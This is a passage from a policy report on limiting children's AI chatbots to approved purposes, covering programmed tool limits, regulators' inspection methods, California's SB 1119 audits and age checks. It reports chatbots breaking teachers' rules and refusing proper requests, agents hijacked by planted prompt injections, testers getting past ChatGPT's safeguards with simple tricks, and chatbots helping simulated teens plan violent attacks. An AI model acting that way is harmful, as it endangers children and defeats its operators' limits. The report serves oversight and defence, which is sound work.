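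The results also depend heavily on the share of off-topic requests that are disguised, and the share used here is invented. If half were disguised, the Qwen-3 tutor would answer about 360 of the off-topic requests. Nobody knows the real share for children. Most would presumably ask openly for something like a joke, but a trick that works can spread quickly through a school. Exam questions are also a poor substitute for personal remarks such as "nobody sat with me at lunch", which a tutor should probably answer briefly anyway.

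A persistent child may get past a model that rarely fails on a single request. If a model misses 5% of disguised requests and each attempt is independent, a child who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Such a model could be a reasonable safeguard for a homework tutor, but it wouldn't make the tutor "unable to respond" off topic, as New York's exemption requires.

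### Chatbots that teachers set up

There is less evidence from real classrooms. The most relevant study, *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), examined 900 conversations between users and 35 chatbots that college educators had set up on Playlab, one of the tools in New York City's high-school pilots. The researchers had each teacher's instructions, so they could compare what the chatbot did with what the teacher wanted. An AI judge, which they had checked against human labels, did most of the classification.

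The chatbot did something the teacher had expressly forbidden, such as writing a student's essay, in 16.6% of conversations. In at most 10%, it followed the user off the subject without steering back, and in at most 10% it refused a proper request. The most common fault was skipping a step the teacher had asked for, which happened in 53.8% of conversations.

These rates look much better than the worst ones in OffTopicEval, but they are measured per conversation, and many students probably never tried to change the subject. All the users were also adults, and a bored child might test the limits more often than a college student working on an assignment.

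Liu and colleagues then added standard reminders around the teachers' instructions and tried ten of the chatbots on 200 college students, half with the reminders and half without. Forbidden actions fell from 12.1% of conversations to 5.0%. But chatbots gave full answers too early in 9.8% of conversations, up from 6.0%. The researchers suspect that telling the chatbots to ask fewer questions led them to answer sooner.

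Many teachers don't write limits. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) found explicit restrictions in only 29.8% of the prompts that school teachers wrote for their pupils' chatbots, and no prompt contained more than one type. The most common restriction told the AI not to give direct answers, which doesn't keep it on the subject. If a law relied on teachers or parents to type in a purpose, as the America First Policy Institute suggests parents could, the platform would need to supply good default limits.

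A company with its own engineers can do more. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Khan Academy builds Khanmigo. Each feature has its own instructions, safeguards and sequence of steps. When a pupil brings in an outside problem, the system classifies it as a step-by-step mathematics problem, a more general question about mathematics or science, a humanities question or a request for help with an essay, then gives a different kind of help for each. The main safeguard checks what pupils type. The paper reports how often Khanmigo gives away answers and makes mathematical mistakes, but not how often it goes off subject, the figure an official applying a purpose rule would most want.

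### Why actions are easier to limit than talk

Fraction Friend becomes an agent if its operator lets it do things as well as talk. Suppose it can open practice websites, order a set of fraction tiles and email the teacher. To do any of these, the model has to send a structured request, known as a tool call, which names a tool and gives details such as an address or a price. An ordinary program can check those details before the request is carried out.

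| Limit | Rule for Fraction Friend | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calculator, browser, shop and email only | The name of the tool |
| Sites | Two practice websites | The web address |
| Spending | At most $10 a month | The price, added to this month's earlier orders |
| Contacts | The mathematics teacher only | The recipient's address |

If the model tries to email anyone else, the program blocks the message even if the child has persuaded the model to send it, because the program doesn't process the conversation. But a program that simple can't distinguish a kind sentence meant as encouragement from one that starts a friendship.

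Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, estimated how many rules a program can enforce in this way. They sorted 126 rules for an airline and customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. A program could enforce 93 of them (74%), nearly all with simple checks. For example, the airline agent can't cancel a flight the passenger has already taken, and a program can enforce that rule by looking up the flight.

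The remaining rules covered tone and personality, inventing information, following a procedure in order, and common sense. Most objections to companion chatbots concern tone and personality, so a program can't stop an AI friend from telling a child that it loves her, though it can stop the AI from buying her a present.

When the rules appeared only in the written instructions, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The programmed checks eliminated those violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before, apparently because a blocked agent could try something else. Better models also help. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut violations on one set of tests from 52% of runs to 20%, but that is still too high for a rule such as a parent's spending limit.

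Writing the instructions more formally may not help much either. *ScopeBench* (2026), which gives agents computer-security tasks with written limits, found no significant difference in violations between limits given in a terse message and in a formal document.

Hong and colleagues also found that an agent's job has to be narrow for its rules to be clear. Of the 80 collections of agent tests they reviewed, 55 were for general-purpose agents, and none of those 55 set checkable rules that applied across tasks. Somebody can list every permitted action for a tutor with four tools in an hour, but nobody can list them all for an assistant that can operate a whole computer.

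### An approved list for an agent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built Progent, a system that works much like an approved list. A policy specifies which tools an agent may use and which details it may fill in, and the system blocks any tool call the policy doesn't allow.

The list can change during a task. If a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs described in an email, nobody can know which tools it needs until it has read the email. A language model drafts the policy and suggests changes as the task proceeds. A mathematical checker then checks whether each new policy permits anything that the old one didn't. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, but any change that adds a permission needs approval. In the tests only 6% of changes needed approval, so a parent approving them wouldn't be interrupted constantly.

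Shi's team tested Progent against hidden instructions that an attacker plants in emails or web pages to make an agent misbehave. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one standard set of tests and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another. The approver in these tests approved every change, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the changes properly, none of the attacks succeeded.

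The results are impressive, but the attackers were outsiders trying to hijack an adult's agent. With a purpose rule, the child herself may want the agent to break its limits. She can't argue with the checker, but she may well know her mother's password and could use it to get around the limits.

Progent also doesn't restrict what the agent says or writes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises it for covering only tool calls and for relying on people to write correct and complete policies. Fraction Friend could use only its four tools and still discuss a pupil's loneliness with her at length, or put something unsuitable in an email to her teacher.

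### What breaks the limits

Open browsing is the most obvious weakness. An agent that can visit any website can reach a general chatbot, a game or a shop through its browser, even if the list of approved tools excludes them. Limiting the agent to a short list of sites helps only while those sites keep to a narrow purpose. Search pages now include AI answers, so approving a search engine for homework also approves a general-purpose model.

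Some agents work by looking at the screen and clicking on it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover these agents, because a request to click on a particular spot doesn't show whether the button there turns a page or buys a game. They suggest that a policy might one day confine an agent to certain regions of the screen, but an agent for children would be much easier to control if it couldn't click on the screen.

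Calls to other agents cause a similar problem. Suppose Fraction Friend can't buy anything but can ask a shopping agent for help. Its own list then does little to prevent purchases unless the shopping agent inherits its limits. If the shopping agent can recruit a third agent, the limits have to apply to that agent too, and to any others it recruits.

Updates can also change how a system behaves after it has passed its tests. Khan Academy's engineers removed some detailed guidance that one component had been sending to Khanmigo, partly to make it respond faster. Khanmigo then gave away final answers 85.5% less often, but pupils' active engagement fell by 18%. The engineers measured both effects because they were running an experiment, but a smaller company might not notice the side effects of a similar change.

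An update to an approved tool can let an agent do more without any change to the list of approved tools. For example, if the maker of an approved email tool adds group chats but keeps the tool's name, a program that checks only the name against the list will still allow it. The list therefore needs to record each tool's version and what that version can do.

### How others could recognise a child's agent

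The limits described so far apply to the agent itself. Websites, shops and other agents could also refuse to deal with a child's agent if they could recognise it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a digital authorisation that a person gives to an agent and that others can verify. A website could use it to check that a visitor is an AI agent, which person it acts for and what it has permission to do. People already grant a similar permission when they let one app read their calendar in another. A parent could in principle authorise Fraction Friend to use two practice sites, and a gambling site could check the authorisation and find that the agent had no permission to use it.

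*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as one chat session. Chan and colleagues, who wrote it, think these identifiers are most justified when the system makes payments or contacts people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could carry certificates and link any helper agents to the original one. That would help with the shopping agent, because the shop could trace the order back to a tutor with no permission to buy.

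Restrictions on agents are most developed for payments. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google has a protocol in which the user signs an authorisation tied to the contents of a specific transaction, OpenAI and Stripe have one for checkout, and Visa has one that lets merchants verify an agent. The paper proposes setting aside money from the remaining allowance before approving a purchase. Otherwise, an agent with $10 left could place two $8 orders at the same time, and each would appear to be within the limit.

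An identifier shows who is responsible for an agent, but it doesn't make the agent behave well, and it does little good if websites ignore it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. This risk matters more for children. If a label showed every website that an agent belongs to a nine-year-old, honest companies could use it to protect her, but dishonest ones could use it to find her. It would be safer to reveal only the permission, such as "may not buy", and not her age.

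### Model, app, app store or device

A government that adopted an approved list would also have to decide who applies it. At least four parties could apply it, and each can see something different.

| Level | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some kinds of answer, in every product built on the model | The purpose of each product, and often the user's age |
| App | Off-topic answers and tool calls in that product | Everything the child does in other apps |
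| App store | Products that aren't on the list | Conversations, later changes on the company's servers, and websites |
| Device | Unlisted apps and sites, including chatbots on the web | What happens inside a permitted app, and other devices |

The model is a poor place to enforce a list of approved purposes, because many different products use the same model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it further and change what it refuses. The maker can still make the model refuse to help anyone with a few things, but that bans particular behaviour whatever the purpose.

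The app's operator can best restrict the scope, since it writes the instructions, chooses the classifier and decides which tools to connect. But it has a financial reason to be lenient if children stay longer when the tutor chats off topic.

An app store can keep unapproved products away from children's accounts, and it already deals with the developers. But a developer can change a chatbot's instructions or model without sending the store a new version of the app, so the store would need to require developers to report such changes. It would also have no control over a chatbot that children open in a browser.

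A device can block both apps and websites, so it is the only one of the four that can enforce the rule's ban on everything not on the list. But it can't distinguish a child checking her algebra in ChatGPT from the same child confiding in the chatbot, so it has to allow or block the whole product unless the operator offers a separate narrow version with its own app or address.

Progent can run in two of these places. Developers can build it into an agent, where it can check every tool. Users can instead route an existing agent's traffic through it without changing the agent, which would suit a parent or a school, but then it can't check tools that the company has built into the agent.

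The most workable arrangement would probably split the job between the operator and the child's device. The operator would keep the tutor on its subject and set programmed limits on its tools, sites, spending and contacts, while the device would block products that hadn't been approved. Either measure alone would leave a large gap, because a child with a well-restricted tutor could still open another chatbot, and blocking unapproved products wouldn't keep an approved tutor from acting as the child's friend.

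## How could a regulator check compliance?

An operator can limit what a tutor says, and a device can block unapproved products, but a regulator still has to check whether those limits work. The table lists seven kinds of evidence a regulator could use. The first five are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, and the last two can reveal problems that the others miss.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Cost | Privacy price |
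|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | What the operator says it does | Failures the operator overlooks or leaves out | Very low | Almost none |
| Design documents | What the operator meant to build | How the product behaves with children | Days of expert time per product | Low |
| Test accounts posing as children | How the product answers chosen messages | Topics nobody thought to test | Low once software sends the messages | None for real children |
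| Independent audits | Whether the operator has safeguards and follows them | Failures its records don't show | High, usually for the operator | Low to moderate |
| Samples of real conversations | What children use the product for | Very rare events | Moderate | High |
| Incident reports | Serious failures that somebody noticed | Harm nobody reported | Low | High for the families involved |
| Researcher access | Patterns the regulator didn't look for | Whatever the operator doesn't hand over | Low for the regulator | Moderate to high |

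### Reports and documents

California already relies partly on company reports. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Under SB 1119, they must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and publish a child safety policy.

Such reports have the same weakness as the ones television stations sent to the FCC, because the company chooses what to describe. SB 1119 partly addresses this problem by requiring an operator that tests its chatbot only on public benchmarks, whose questions it can see in advance, to explain why it did no other testing.

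Internal documents are harder to tailor to an inspection because staff write most of them for other reasons. For Fraction Friend, the hypothetical mathematics tutor, an inspector could read the standing instructions, the test results and the targets that managers set. If the targets reward the team for the minutes children spend with the tutor each evening, the company will struggle to argue that it wants children to learn fractions and log off. But the documents can't show whether the model follows its instructions.

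### Test accounts

An inspector can learn more by opening an account as a 13-year-old. Common Sense Media's testers did this with ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026, promising to alert parents. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes a tester who said she had cut herself before and wanted to go deeper. She spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself on a new account linked to a parent's, and the parent received no alert. Longer conversations on other accounts, some lasting an hour, also produced no alerts.

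The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the new mode launched. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as promised, but some protections worked less well in the new mode. According to Fowler, ChatGPT also did children's homework for them, which matters for any rule that depends on a product being educational.

Prosecutors can use evidence from tests of how a chatbot responds to children. In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful. The figure was 82% when testers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the group's earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI.

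That earlier research, from 2025, shows why the method matters as much as the percentage. Education Week reports that the group invented three 13-year-olds, wrote 20 prompts for each and collected 1,200 responses, so it must have sent each of the 60 prompts about 20 times. The group judged 638 responses (53%) harmful. But Commbox's *Fake friend* notes that the researchers sent these prompts through the API, the connection software developers use to reach a model, so the 53% doesn't show what protections a child's account would have added.

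Inspectors can also send the same messages to several products and compare the replies. In late 2025, the group and CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys who seemed to be planning violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time on average, but that Claude reliably discouraged the would-be attackers. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the test collected 720 responses in total and that Perplexity and Meta AI helped almost every time.

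Companies may be willing to test one another's products. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. A regulator could accept such evidence as a tip, since competitors are likely to look hard for a product's faults, but it should repeat the tests before acting on them.

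Inspectors who pose as children may breach a company's terms of use, so the law would need to permit this. It should also forbid operators from treating test accounts differently. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An operator could try something similar if inspectors' accounts were all a day old and came from the same office. Tests on new accounts would also miss the attachment a child may form to a chatbot over months, so inspectors would have to keep some accounts going for a long time.

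### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose inspectors hold 3,000 test conversations with Fraction Friend and it stays within its limits in all of them. If its true breach rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result in *n* tests is:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inspectors run 3,000 tests and find no breaches, they can be 95% confident that the tutor breaches its limits in fewer than about 0.1% of conversations. The chance of finding no breaches at a breach rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 0.05 when *p* is about 0.001. When no test finds a breach, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same upper limit.

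| Clean tests | Breach rate is probably below | Breaches still possible in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A popular chatbot could easily hold a million conversations with children in a day, so it could pass 3,000 tests and still breach its limits 1,000 times a day. The true number of breaches may be much lower, or zero. But a chatbot that breaches its limits once in 10,000 conversations has about a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and it would breach them about 100 times a day.

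The calculation assumes that each test is an independent random sample of the conversations children have. Sending 60 prompts 20 times each yields 1,200 responses but covers only 60 situations. Inspectors need thousands of different conversations, including ones with misspelt messages, slang and half-finished sentences, and long chats that change subject, such as from fractions to football.

A regulator can miss most breaches if its tests are unrealistic. Suppose a child repeatedly pushes an AI tutor to chat off-topic in 1% of real conversations, and the tutor does so in a fifth of those but never fails otherwise. It would then breach its restriction in 0.2% of conversations, or 2,000 in a million. If polite adults wrote the tests and never pushed, the tutor would pass them all. OffTopicEval found a similar gap, with models refusing most plain off-topic requests but answering many disguised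 ones.

The result also applies only to the version the inspectors tested. If Fraction Friend's maker changes the instructions or the model every week, repeating the 3,000 tests each time would take 156,000 conversations a year. Software can hold these conversations cheaply and mark most of them, but it makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, it will report about 30 false breaches in every 3,000 tests, so a person has to read the flagged conversations.

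### The audits in SB 1119

California's SB 1119 requires outside audits of companion chatbots that children can use. The state's definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to include some tutors. The operator must get a first audit by 1 January 2029 or before launching the chatbot, whichever is later, and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, so Fraction Friend's small maker would not need an audit before then.

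The auditor must be independent of the operator and reports on whether the operator has set up policies and practices to comply with the law and followed them. These include crisis procedures, default settings for children, limits on what the chatbot may say and the use of children's data. The report also describes how the operator tested its safeguards, any serious failures to comply with the law and which senior staff are responsible.

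The auditor may see all the documents it reasonably needs, but the operator can restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read them on the operator's premises. The law does not expressly require the auditor to try out the chatbot. The audit covers safety, privacy and discrimination, so a chatbot could pass without teaching anything or staying on a subject.

The law probably won't require a lead auditor to sign the results under penalty of perjury, although the legislature's summary mentions this requirement, which would make a knowingly false certification a crime. The statute, which GovBuddy reproduces, contains two versions of the audit section, and the one with the perjury signature takes effect only if a separate bill, AB 1405, failed. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, so the version without the signature should apply.

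AB 1405 requires the auditor to sign and date a statement that it followed the rules for audits, but doesn't mention perjury. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on a state register, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out these audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work, have financial interests that would impair their independence, or seek a job with the company during the audit. Accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead.

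The reports became much harder for outsiders to see as the bill went through the legislature. The table compares the draft that an Assembly committee approved on 1 July 2026 with the two that followed. The amendment dates come from LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), and the texts come from CalMatters (2026).

| | Draft of 25 June | Draft of 17 August | Law, as amended on 28 August |
|---|---|---|---|
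| Regular audits | Every year | Every two years | Every two years |
| Extra audit | No separate rule | Before any substantial modification | Before a substantial modification that raises the risk to children |
| Who gets the full report | The Attorney General, from the auditor | The Attorney General, from the auditor | The operator, with the Attorney General able to request it "for cause" |
| Access for researchers | Anonymised audit data on request | Anonymised audit data on request | None |

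Under the final law, the operator sends the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days and posts a shorter one online within 90 days. A responsible officer confirms that the summary is accurate, but expressly "not under penalty of perjury". The Attorney General can request the full report if there is cause, and the operator may black out trade secrets and private information. The report stays confidential, though the Attorney General can use it to enforce the law.

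The law doesn't define "for cause", and the best reason to ask for a report may appear only in the full report. The summary has to describe the auditor's findings on any serious departures from the law. That should give the Attorney General some warning, although the operator, not the auditor, writes the summary.

Reasonable arguments support the weaker version. Legislators wanted to protect companies' proprietary information, and auditors may get franker answers if competitors can't read the results. Oakland Privacy, a group that supported the bill with changes, had itself recommended audits every two years, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Cost may also have mattered. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) projected "major" yearly costs to the Attorney General under an April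 draft that required annual public reports on the audits, and noted that the number of operators was unknown.

The rule on modifications leaves a larger gap. SB 1119 requires an operator to reassess the risks before releasing a substantial modification, defined as an update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. The operator needs a new audit only if its own assessment shows that the risk to children has increased. If a company switches to a chattier model and decides that the risk is unchanged, up to two years could pass before an auditor reviews that decision.

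The penalties can be large, but prosecutors can seek them only after learning of a violation. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a faulty default setting affected 10,000 children, the maximum penalty for negligence would be $50 million.

### Certifiers that companies pay

A private certifier paid by the companies it checks risks losing customers to a more lenient one. This risk exists under the United States' Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves "safe harbour" programmes, which check whether their member companies protect children's data. Members pay for the programme, and the law treats those that follow its rules as complying with the federal ones.

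TRUSTe ran one of these programmes and also sold privacy seals to ordinary websites. It told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and the company agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000. In 2017 it paid New York State another $100,000 to settle claims that it had failed to check children's websites properly for tracking software. In 2021 Aristotle International left the safe-harbour scheme after the FTC raised concerns that the company wasn't monitoring its members adequately.

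Certification can also attract untrustworthy sites, even if certifiers do every check they promise. The economist Benjamin Edelman checked websites that held TRUSTe's seal against independent data on which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. He found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Economists call this adverse selection. Dubious sites have more to gain from a seal than well-known, honest shops do, so they apply if the checks are easy to pass.

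A seal for "educational AI" could attract the wrong companies. The maker of a companion chatbot would gain more from it than an established textbook publisher would, especially if the seal let the chatbot escape a ban. Tougher checks would deter some of these companies, which would expect to fail them.

California is building a market for private checks on AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.

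The rules on independence should prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the operator still chooses and pays its auditor. A regulator could remove that choice by collecting a fee from every operator and assigning the auditors itself. It should also make clear what an auditor's registration means. AB 1405 requires the state's website to say that registration isn't an endorsement, but auditors must display their registration numbers in advertisements, and some parents may mistake the number for a sign of approval.

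### Real conversations and incidents

Records of real conversations are the best evidence of what children use a product for. Suppose inspectors draw 3,000 of Fraction Friend's conversations at random and find 30 in which it acts as a friend. They would estimate that this happens in 1% of conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%. Test accounts can't produce that estimate, because the inspectors make up the children's messages.

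Keeping conversations for a regulator to check puts children's privacy at serious risk. A child may have told the tutor about her parents' divorce or an eating disorder, and someone who knows her might recognise the story even without her name. Reasonable answers on how long to keep conversations differ widely, as two drafts of SB 1119 show. The June draft would have required operators to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. The draft of 17 August would have required operators to keep them for as long as the chatbot was available plus ten years.

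The final law requires operators to keep records only when two conditions are met. The conversation must point to serious self-harm or a risk of it, and the operator must either have warned a parent of an imminent threat or know that the child has died or seriously harmed herself. Operators must keep these records for at least three years. Limiting the requirement to these cases protects other children's privacy, but a regulator may have no ordinary conversations to sample. A purpose rule would need to separately require operators to keep a small random sample of conversations for a short time.

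Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Operators covered by SB 1119 must let outsiders report risks to children, and the Attorney General must open a public complaints channel by 2028. The reports can't show how often products break the rules, though, because many children won't tell anyone what happened, and a well-known product will attract more complaints than a worse but little-known one. Few people complained about educational television, although many weak programmes were labelled educational.

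Researchers could study questions that a regulator has no time for, such as whether pupils who confide in an AI tutor also stop doing their exercises. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general urged AI companies to let academics and civil-society groups test systems before release and publish the results without the company's approval. SB 1119 grants neither right. Researchers with access to conversations would have to work in secure systems, and even then more strangers would read what children wrote.

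### Finding out who is a child

All these checks depend on the operator knowing which users are children. SB 1119's audits apply only to operators that allow children. If a company bars children, its chatbot goes unaudited, and only the company's age check keeps children from using it.

The methods of age assurance make different mistakes. Software that estimates age from a face is quick, but in an Australian government trial in 2025 it guessed people's ages to within 18 months in only about 85% of cases. It could easily mistake a 15-year-old for a 16-year-old, who is old enough for a social media account in Australia. Companies can also predict age from how someone writes and what they ask about. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, a service with a million child users would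 give about 120,000 of them the adult version.

An operator can reduce this error by treating users of uncertain age as children, but it will then misclassify more adults, who may have to prove their age with an identity document. Those documents are attractive to thieves. In 2025 Discord, a chat service, said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which it had collected for age checks.

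California is trying a method that reveals less about the child. From 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age, and the device will send apps only an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The app doesn't need to see the child's face or name. But the signal is only as accurate as the age the parent entered, and it will be wrong whenever a child borrows an adult's tablet.

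SB 1119 also lets operators skip the age check if they give every user the protections meant for children. This option would suit a narrow tutor such as Fraction Friend much better than ChatGPT, since few adults would mind a fractions tutor that refuses romantic conversation.

### A workable inspection scheme

A regulator could combine these tools so that each covers some of the others' gaps. For Fraction Friend, the scheme might work like this:

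1. **Registration.** The company files the tutor's subject and age group, its standing instructions, the version of the underlying model and a list of any tools it can use. It names a senior person who is responsible for the entry.
2. **Entry test.** An auditor assigned by the regulator holds 3,000 off-topic conversations and 3,000 proper lessons with the tutor. The tutor has to meet one limit for off-topic answers and another for refusing proper questions. The auditor keeps the tests secret and bases them on messages from children who have taken part with their parents' consent.
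3. **Updates.** The company logs every change to the model or instructions and runs a shorter public test before release. The regulator, not the company, decides which changes require the full test again.
4. **Test accounts.** Inspectors use a changing set of invented children throughout the year. They keep some accounts for months and use ordinary home connections, so the company can't easily recognise them.
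5. **Conversation sample.** The company keeps 3,000 random conversations for 30 days, after telling families that it may do so. Software on the company's own systems flags possible breaches. Two trained reviewers read the flagged conversations and 300 of the others, then take away only the totals.
6. **Incidents.** The company reports serious harm within a few days, and parents, teachers and children can report directly to the regulator. Inspectors may open the record of a reported conversation but not the rest of the child's history.
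7. **Penalties and publication.** The regulator publishes the results for each version. It can order a repair, then stop the company from accepting new child users, then fine it, and finally take the tutor off the approved list.

Reviewers read the 300 unflagged conversations to check whether the software missed any breaches. If they find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged conversations contain one. This check is much less precise than the entry test, but reading all 3,000 would expose far more children's secrets.

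Graded penalties matter because a regulator whose only penalty is drastic may rarely use it, as the FCC's record with licences showed. A regulator that can pause new sign-ups for a month is more likely to act on a moderate failure.

The scheme would be expensive. If the approved list had 500 products and each needed 200 hours of work a year, the regulator would need about 60 full-time staff or the equivalent in auditors' time. For comparison, California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on enrolling AI auditors under a 2025 draft, not including the audits themselves, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

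## What are the main objections, and do other kinds of rule avoid them?

Even if a regulator had the staff to inspect every approved product properly, critics would still object that an approved list takes useful tools away from children, pushes them towards worse ones and, in the United States, probably violates the First Amendment. Some child-safety campaigners worry instead that products used for education can be dangerous too.

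### Losing useful tools

Americans argued about children's access to AI most openly over California's AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The bill required companion chatbots for under-18s to be "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of harmful behaviour, including offering therapy without a professional's supervision. Although it didn't restrict chatbots to approved purposes, opponents feared that it would also deprive children of AI tutors.

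In his veto message, reproduced in Tosney's legislative analysis *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), Newsom wrote that adolescents must learn how AI works and how to check its output for bias and misinformation. He said the state couldn't "prepare our youth for a future where AI is ubiquitous" by keeping them away from it. Lima-Strong's *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025) reports that TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, complained that the bill threatened "valuable AI-driven learning tools". A coalition led by the trade association CCIA predicted that companies would shut minors out of general-purpose models altogether.

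The bill's wording gave some support to this objection. "Not foreseeably capable" comes close to requiring a guarantee, and even 3,000 test conversations without a problem can't show that a chatbot will never encourage an eating disorder. The bill also let families sue, so a cautious company might have decided that turning children away was cheaper than risking lawsuits.

Supporters replied that they had already narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and a closed list of the worst behaviour. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, argued in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) that companies would only have had to meet "fundamental safety requirements" before offering companions to minors. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, accused Newsom of siding with "Big Tech" over families whose children had died after using AI companions. The bill had passed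 its final votes by 60 to 8 in the Assembly and 31 to 6 in the Senate. Newsom did accept some regulation eleven months later, when he signed SB 1119, with its audits and default limits.

A purpose rule would address TechNet's complaint better than AB 1064 did, because it would explicitly allow AI tutors. It would do less to address Newsom's, because pupils could study AI in an approved course but would get little practice judging the answers of the general chatbots they will use as adults.

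When the Business Council of New York State opposed an early version of the state's chatbot bill, it argued that children from lower-income homes use AI as a substitute for private tutoring and would lose the most if companies withdrew it. An approved list could have a similar effect if the cost of audits and trials drove free AI tutors off the market, since richer families could hire a human tutor instead.

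But the loss may be smaller than it sounds. In the Turkish school experiment, pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam than those who had only a textbook. A government could also pay for every child to have access to several approved tutors, which would help poorer pupils more than leaving them with whatever is free.

Emotional support is harder to replace. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) points out that more than half of rural America is short of mental-health professionals and that a chatbot is available at any hour. Some teenagers also want to ask about sexuality or illness without their parents knowing. A list limited to education would reduce these conversations to a brief referral to human help.

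But a list could include mental health as a purpose with its own standards. Ambrose recommends a Utah law under which licensed therapists take part in developing mental-health chatbots, and testing has to ensure that the chatbots pose no greater risk than therapy with a person. A company couldn't meet those standards just by relabeling an AI friend as a wellness coach.

### What Australian children did instead

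Critics also warn that children who lose access to a mainstream product will move to one with weaker safeguards. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s offers some early evidence. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave shortly before or around the start of the ban with those they gave about three months after it began.

| Measure | Before | After three months |
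|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online video games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Used Pinterest in the past four weeks | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used Reddit, a restricted platform, in the past four weeks | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

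The children didn't report using AI chatbots significantly more often. The increases in messaging and gaming look like displacement from the banned platforms, but eSafety, which enforces the ban, cautions that shifts between platforms may be ordinary fluctuations. The survey had no comparison group, and the children were a few months older, at an age when many start messaging more.

About seven in ten children who had an account before the ban still had one afterwards, so they had little reason to go elsewhere. Half of the children with accounts said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and only 7.4% had used a VPN, software that can disguise a user's location. The University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) reports on a separate study of 408 adolescents, in which more than 85% of those under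 16 were still using restricted platforms. In Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, a researcher distinguishes legislating a restriction from enforcing it.

We therefore can't yet learn from Australia where children go when a ban works. A well-enforced purpose rule might push more children to other AI tools, because unrestricted chatbots are easy to find and anyone can download an open-weight model.

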